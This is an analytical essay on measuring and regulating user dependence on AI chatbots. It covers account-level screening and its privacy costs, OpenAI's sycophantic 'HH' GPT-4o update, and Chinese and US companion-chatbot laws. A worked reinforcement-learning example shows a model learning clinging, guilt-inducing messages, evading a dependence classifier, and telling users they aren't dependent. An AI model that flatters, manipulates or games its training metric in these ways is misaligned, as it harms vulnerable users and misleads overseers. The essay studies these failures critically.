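Comparing an account's current use with its past use assumes that the account shows all of one person's chatbot use. If a man moves his nightly conversations from ChatGPT to Replika, he appears to have recovered in ChatGPT's records and to have suddenly formed a new habit in Replika's. If he splits two hours evenly between four services, he looks like a moderate user on each.

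French researchers could partly solve this for gambling because the national regulator collected records from all licensed operators of poker, horse betting and sports betting, and merged each player's accounts. The records still missed some gambling. Perrot and colleagues checked whether wrong results could be explained, for example because the person gambled mainly offline or had problems with a type of game missing from the data. When they excluded the errors they could explain, the first model's sensitivity rose from 75% to 85%. The higher figure is somewhat inflated, since they removed only people the model had got wrong, but it suggests how much a partial record can miss. In the Australian research, the number of gambling accounts a person held was one of the more important survey answers, and a single company can't see that number.

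Shared accounts cause the opposite error. If a couple share a subscription, his daytime spreadsheets and her late-night worries look like one person's use, and his work lowers the proportion of emotional conversations. If their teenage son then starts using the account, night-time use and affectionate language may rise sharply although neither adult has changed. Asking who is typing would help, but people share accounts partly to avoid paying for two, so they may not say.

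### The privacy cost of screening

Better screening generally needs more surveillance. Phang and colleagues could describe groups by storing only labels. To screen individuals, an operator would have to attach a judgement about someone's emotional state to their account, keep it up to date, and act on it. In the example of a million users, it would hold such a judgement on 51,125 people and be wrong about 49,925 of them. Even a correct flag might distress someone who had confided in the chatbot because they didn't want anyone to know.

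Merging records across companies would reduce the errors from split use, but it would also give one organisation access to a person's conversations with an assistant, a companion app and perhaps a therapy chatbot. A gambler's deposits reveal a good deal, but a year of late-night conversations can reveal an affair, an illness or a plan to leave a job, and much of that information would concern other people who had not consented.

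Even testing whether screening works requires linking questionnaire answers to real logs. Perrot and colleagues obtained written consent for this, and Phang and colleagues hold that users should be told about any experiment on their emotional well-being and included only if they opt in. Requiring consent is right, but it limits the evidence. People who hide their reliance from their families may be the least willing to join such a study, so a test could perform well among volunteers and still miss many of the people it was meant to find.

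## What happens when companies, laws and training act on these signs

A company that runs a chatbot counts daily use as a success, but daily use is also one of the proposed signs of reliance. The product team may therefore try to raise a number that the safety team treats as a warning. A man who asks three times a day whether his racing heart is dangerous raises the daily return rate as much as someone who looks up a new recipe every evening.

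### Return rates at OpenAI

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told them that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. By April 2025, they report, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the company.

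That month, engineers built many versions of an update to GPT-4o, the default model at the time, and narrowed them to the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered people and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April, and two days later decided to withdraw it because users were complaining about the flattery.

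OpenAI's teams concluded that the flattery came from training, where they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. User approval shaped the candidates during training, and then approval and the daily return rate helped OpenAI choose HH from among them. This could happen without anyone wanting users to become dependent. HH was live too briefly to show whether it made anyone reliant.

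OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the newspaper that the company pays attention to whether people return, since this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Most people who return probably do find it useful, but the return rate would look the same if they came back because they couldn't cope without it.

A company can also want daily visits without wanting long sessions. In October 2025, Turley told employees that OpenAI faced unprecedented competitive pressure and that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could meet that goal through short visits from people who would otherwise have skipped a day, without much increase in total minutes.

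### What triggers the companies' safeguards

Break reminders were one idea that came out of the 2025 studies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety researchers thought of suggesting breaks to people in very long sessions, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Three employees said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Nothing came of the idea for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. The sceptics were right that the study couldn't show that long use is harmful, but suggesting a break requires much weaker evidence.

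ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions. Its other safeguards respond to what people write or how old they seem. OpenAI searches conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm, and can alert parents if their child indicates a plan for self-harm. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026), ChatGPT may move users it judges likely to be under 18 to a version that restricts romantic roleplay, among other things. In acute cases, trained reviewers may help decide whether to notify parents with linked accounts or, rarely, the police. Character.AI's restriction on open-ended chat also depends on age.

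These triggers are session length, age and content, not the number of visits or the time of day. The companies' published measures of reliance don't count visits or late-night use either. OpenAI's weekly estimate of emotional attachment and Anthropic's ratings of dependency both come from what people write.

A model can also respond to reliance within the conversation, for example by encouraging someone to talk to a friend. The MIT lab that ran the four-week trial tested GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o, in simulated mental health crises. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GPT-5 did much better than its predecessor but still faltered when the user described feeling addicted to chatbots. A Stanford psychiatrist whose lab also compared the two models said GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

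### Which laws require a company to look for dependence

China, California and New York all require companion chatbots to give timed notices. Of the three, only China also requires action when users show signs of dependence.

| | China | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed notice | After every two hours of continuous use, for everyone | At least every three hours, for users known to be minors | At the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours, for everyone |
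| What the timed notice covers | Time spent | Taking a break, and the fact that the chatbot is not human | The fact that the user is not talking to a human |
| Duty triggered by signs of dependence | A prominent reminder that the content comes from AI | None | None |
| Duty in a crisis | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Refer the user to crisis services | Detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services |

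China's rules for services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026, Japanese translation). They don't cover work assistants or customer service that lack such interaction. Under Article 18, a provider that discovers a user is tending towards excessive dependence or addiction must remind them conspicuously that they are reading AI output. Separately, the provider must give a notice about time to everyone who uses the service continuously for two hours. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists both as responses to signs of dependence, but under that reading most users would not get the notice about time.

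It is less clear whether the rules oblige a provider to look for dependence. The December 2025 draft, Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), explicitly required providers to assess how dependent users were and to intervene if they found addiction. The final text drops that wording. It still requires providers to be able to warn of excessive dependence, which is hard to do without a way to detect it, but it specifies no threshold or questionnaire. A provider could try to comply with a crude rule based on hours of use, or with a classifier run on every conversation.

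In official safety assessments, providers must report how long people use the service, but Just Security points out that emotional dependence has no category of its own. Regulators may therefore learn very little about reliance from these assessments, even if they learn a good deal about usage time.

China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026), describes the rules as requiring platforms to limit excessive use. The text of the rules requires notices for adults but doesn't cap their use. Providers must offer a mode for minors with time limits, and they may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. They also may not make dependence a design goal for users of any age, or flatter users so much that it induces dependence and damages their real relationships.

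Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) quotes a law school dean who expects the rules to move companies away from maximising engagement. The fines alone seem unlikely to do that, because they are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's life or health has been harmed. An order to suspend the service would matter far more to a large company.

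California's *CA SB243* requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and to tell known minors to take breaks. According to the law firm ZwillGen, operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. The law does not require them to measure dependence, and such a requirement would be hard to meet because there is so little agreement on how to measure it.

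An earlier version of the bill targeted the business model more directly. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. This would have regulated the chatbot's behaviour without requiring anyone to decide which users were dependent. Laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect in January 2027 set similar limits for minors, covering reward loops and messages in which the chatbot acts as if it has been abandoned.

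New York imposes the simplest duties. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Its *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires a reminder that the user isn't talking to a human, which operators can provide by tracking only time.

Timed break notices still depend on how continuous use is defined. Someone who messages a companion every 15 minutes all day may easily pass two hours or never build up a session at all, depending on how long a pause ends a session. The man with the racing heart would never get a notice under any reasonable definition. The teenager who reported nearly 13 hours a day would get about six notices a day under the Chinese rule if the use were continuous, and could easily learn to dismiss them without reading them.

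### Do reminders and limits work?

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores gives the reasoning behind the state's notice in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He argues that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment.

The idea that people become less attached to a chatbot when reminded that it is software is a hypothesis, and there is some reason to doubt it. Kirk's participants joined a study to talk to a language model, and many still became attached to it. A reminder in the middle of a conversation might do more than knowledge someone has at the start, but it would have to work by interrupting the mood, since it tells them nothing new. A widower who already knows that his companion is software may find the notice irritating, or painful at 3 a.m.

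The break experiment by Zhao and colleagues slightly supports limits, but its participants had agreed to stop and had their access blocked. A pop-up that closes with one click is a much weaker intervention. Heavy daily users also benefited no more than lighter users, so the study gives no particular reason to aim limits at the people who spend the most time on chatbots.

Evidence from gaming also suggests that curfews would have modest effects. Even if the link Földes found between late play and poor sleep were entirely causal, a curfew that removed an hour of nightly play would help about one player in 20. Age limits also depend on knowing who is playing. According to Just Security, Chinese services use the national ID system to place minors in youth modes, as games do, but minors can get round this by registering with an adult's ID or phone number.

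An operator could easily test reminders directly by randomly assigning companion chatbot users to get no reminder, a reminder about time, or a reminder that the chatbot isn't human, then measuring their dependence and contact with friends a few months later. Counting how many people close the app after a reminder wouldn't be enough, because they might come back ten minutes later or open a different app.

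The start of China's rules showed that a measure against dependence can affect users much more than a notice does. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, the country's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down user-built personas around 15 July, and Tencent's Yuanbao had done so two weeks earlier. The rules didn't ban companions for adults, but they left companies to judge what counted as continuing emotional interaction, and removing the personas was the safe choice. Just Security reports that some users had about ten days' warning before losing a persona modelled on a dead relative, or one they regarded as a lover. Some parents were relieved. ByteDance directed Doubao users to its companion app Maoxiang, and smaller apps kept running, so some users' attachment may have moved to those apps.

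### A marker as a cost in training

Instead of interrupting users, a company could train the model to avoid whatever produces the signs of reliance. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different responses and training strengthens those that earn more reward. A constrained version adds a cost and a budget:

> maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

r is the reward on each day, c is the cost on that day, T is the number of days, and d is the budget. E is the expected value, roughly the average over users and chance. If c is minutes of use and the company wants use to average at most 30 minutes a day over 30 days, d is 900.

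A common way to solve this is to train the model to maximise reward minus λ (lambda) times minutes of use, where λ is the penalty per minute. The algorithm raises λ when users exceed the time budget and lowers it, to a minimum of zero, when they stay under it.

Suppose a companion chatbot can learn one of three styles. Its training reward combines users' ratings with whether they return the next day. All the figures in this example are invented.

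| Style | Visits a day | Minutes per visit | Minutes a day | Reward a day | Dependence after a month (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long evening conversations | 2 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Ends early and encourages other company | 1 | 20 | 20 | 7 | 1.9 |
| Brief, clinging exchanges | 10 | 3 | 30 | 9.5 | 3.6 |

The algorithm uses the minutes and the reward, but not the last column. With no penalty on minutes, it selects long conversations. Once the penalty exceeds about 0.017 points per minute, the clinging style scores higher, because it saves 30 minutes and loses only half a point of reward. It also meets the budget exactly, so the penalty stops rising. The style that encourages other company would score highest only with a penalty above 0.25 points per minute, 15 times as high, which training never reaches.

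The chatbot has learned to end each exchange by saying how much it will worry until the user comes back. Time spent chatting has halved, but dependence has risen by half. The chatbot's behavior requires no scheming, since training keeps whatever scores well. Each visit is also far too short to trigger the notices that the rules require after two or three hours.

The weak point in this example is real, because in Kirk's experiment a warmer chatbot increased attachment even though all participants had the same schedule of conversations.

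The company could add a second penalty, for the number of visits, but each new penalty blocks only one route to reliance. The model might then learn to make each visit more intense, so the company would need a third penalty, for emotional language. That would penalise the clinging, but it could also teach the model to turn cold when someone confides in it, or to avoid the words the classifier detects.

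Measurement errors can also make a time budget easier to meet. Under the four-week trial's rule, which counts each slow exchange as 15 seconds, 40 replies that take two minutes each to read would take up 80 minutes of a person's evening but use only 10 minutes of the budget.

The average can also hide heavy users. If 99 people use the chatbot for 20 minutes a day and one uses it for ten hours, the average is 25.8 minutes, which is within a budget of 30. Because emotional use is concentrated in a few people, a budget for average use could miss most of the harm. A separate limit for each person, or for the heaviest 1%, would work better, though it would also restrict people who use the chatbot heavily without trouble.

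### Using questionnaires instead

A questionnaire would more closely measure what the company wants to reduce. The company could ask users once a month how they would feel without the chatbot and whether they had tried to cut down, then penalise styles that raised the scores. In the example above, a limit of 2.0 on dependence would rule out both the long conversations and the clinging ones.

But the score arrives late, and it is hard to tell what caused it. Someone with the clinging chatbot would have about 300 exchanges in a month and then give a single set of answers. The algorithm would have to determine which of those exchanges affected the score, or whether the cause was something else, such as a bad week at work.

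Questionnaire answers would also be scarce. In a month, a service with a million daily users records 30 million daily totals of minutes spent chatting. If 1.5% of users replied to a questionnaire, in line with the response rate in the French gambling research, the service would have 15,000 scores, or one for every 2,000 daily totals. The people most attached to the chatbot might be the least inclined to answer honestly, especially if they feared losing access to it.

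A company could fill the gaps by training a second model to predict questionnaire scores from logs. This would give quick feedback, but the prediction is just another marker. If the chatbot learns a clinging phrase that the predictor has never seen, dependence could rise while the predicted score stays flat. A chatbot can also distort the questionnaire answers themselves by telling people that they aren't dependent and merely enjoy good conversation. The Chinese rules also generally require providers to get separate consent before training on sensitive personal information from users' conversations, which could limit the predictor's training data.

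Questionnaires may be more useful for choosing between finished models. When OpenAI tested HH, it could have asked random samples of users about dependence after a month with each version. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, about 1,000 completed answers per version would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 between the average scores. That is a small sample for a company with hundreds of millions of users, though the study would delay a release by weeks. Keeping the answers out of training would make the chatbot less likely to learn behavior that improves its scores without reducing dependence.

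### Matching the response to the evidence

The earlier example of screening a million users produced about 42 wrong flags for every correct one. Whether that matters depends on what happens after a user is flagged.

Suppose flagged users see a message suggesting a break, and it takes five seconds to read. For each reliant person who sees it, 42 other people together spend about three and a half minutes reading it. Even a small chance of helping the reliant person could justify that. A company doesn't need to know whether long use causes loneliness before it offers a break, so the objections inside OpenAI were a poor reason to shelve the idea.

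If the company messages a relative of each person it flags, the same error rate means 42 families worried by mistake and 42 people whose private conversations had consequences they never agreed to. Locking accounts would be just as hard to defend, and it could also hurt the one person correctly identified, as the reactions to Replika's sudden change suggest. Before taking intrusive measures, a company needs good evidence both that the person is in trouble and that the measure helps.

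The Chinese rules follow this principle on paper. Signs of dependence lead to a pop-up, but companies reach out to a guardian or emergency contact only over something much more serious, such as a clear sign of suicidal intent or a major financial loss. Evidence of that kind comes mainly from what a person says, and a count of late-night chats can't replace it.

An operator can also ask users about their use, which is a middle option between showing a pop-up and making a phone call. Someone whose night-time use has risen for months could see an optional question about whether they have tried to cut down, with an offer of human help if they say yes. The night-shift nurse can answer no and go back to revising. The widower may also answer no, and the company would then have to accept that it doesn't know enough to do more.

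Mild measures have drawbacks too. People stop reading notices that appear too often, and a company can point to its reminders while it continues to choose models by how many people return each day. Some of the better responses don't require flagging users. China's rules, for instance, require a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and forbid it from prolonging the conversation to keep them there. This protects reliant users without anyone having to identify them and without burdening other users.
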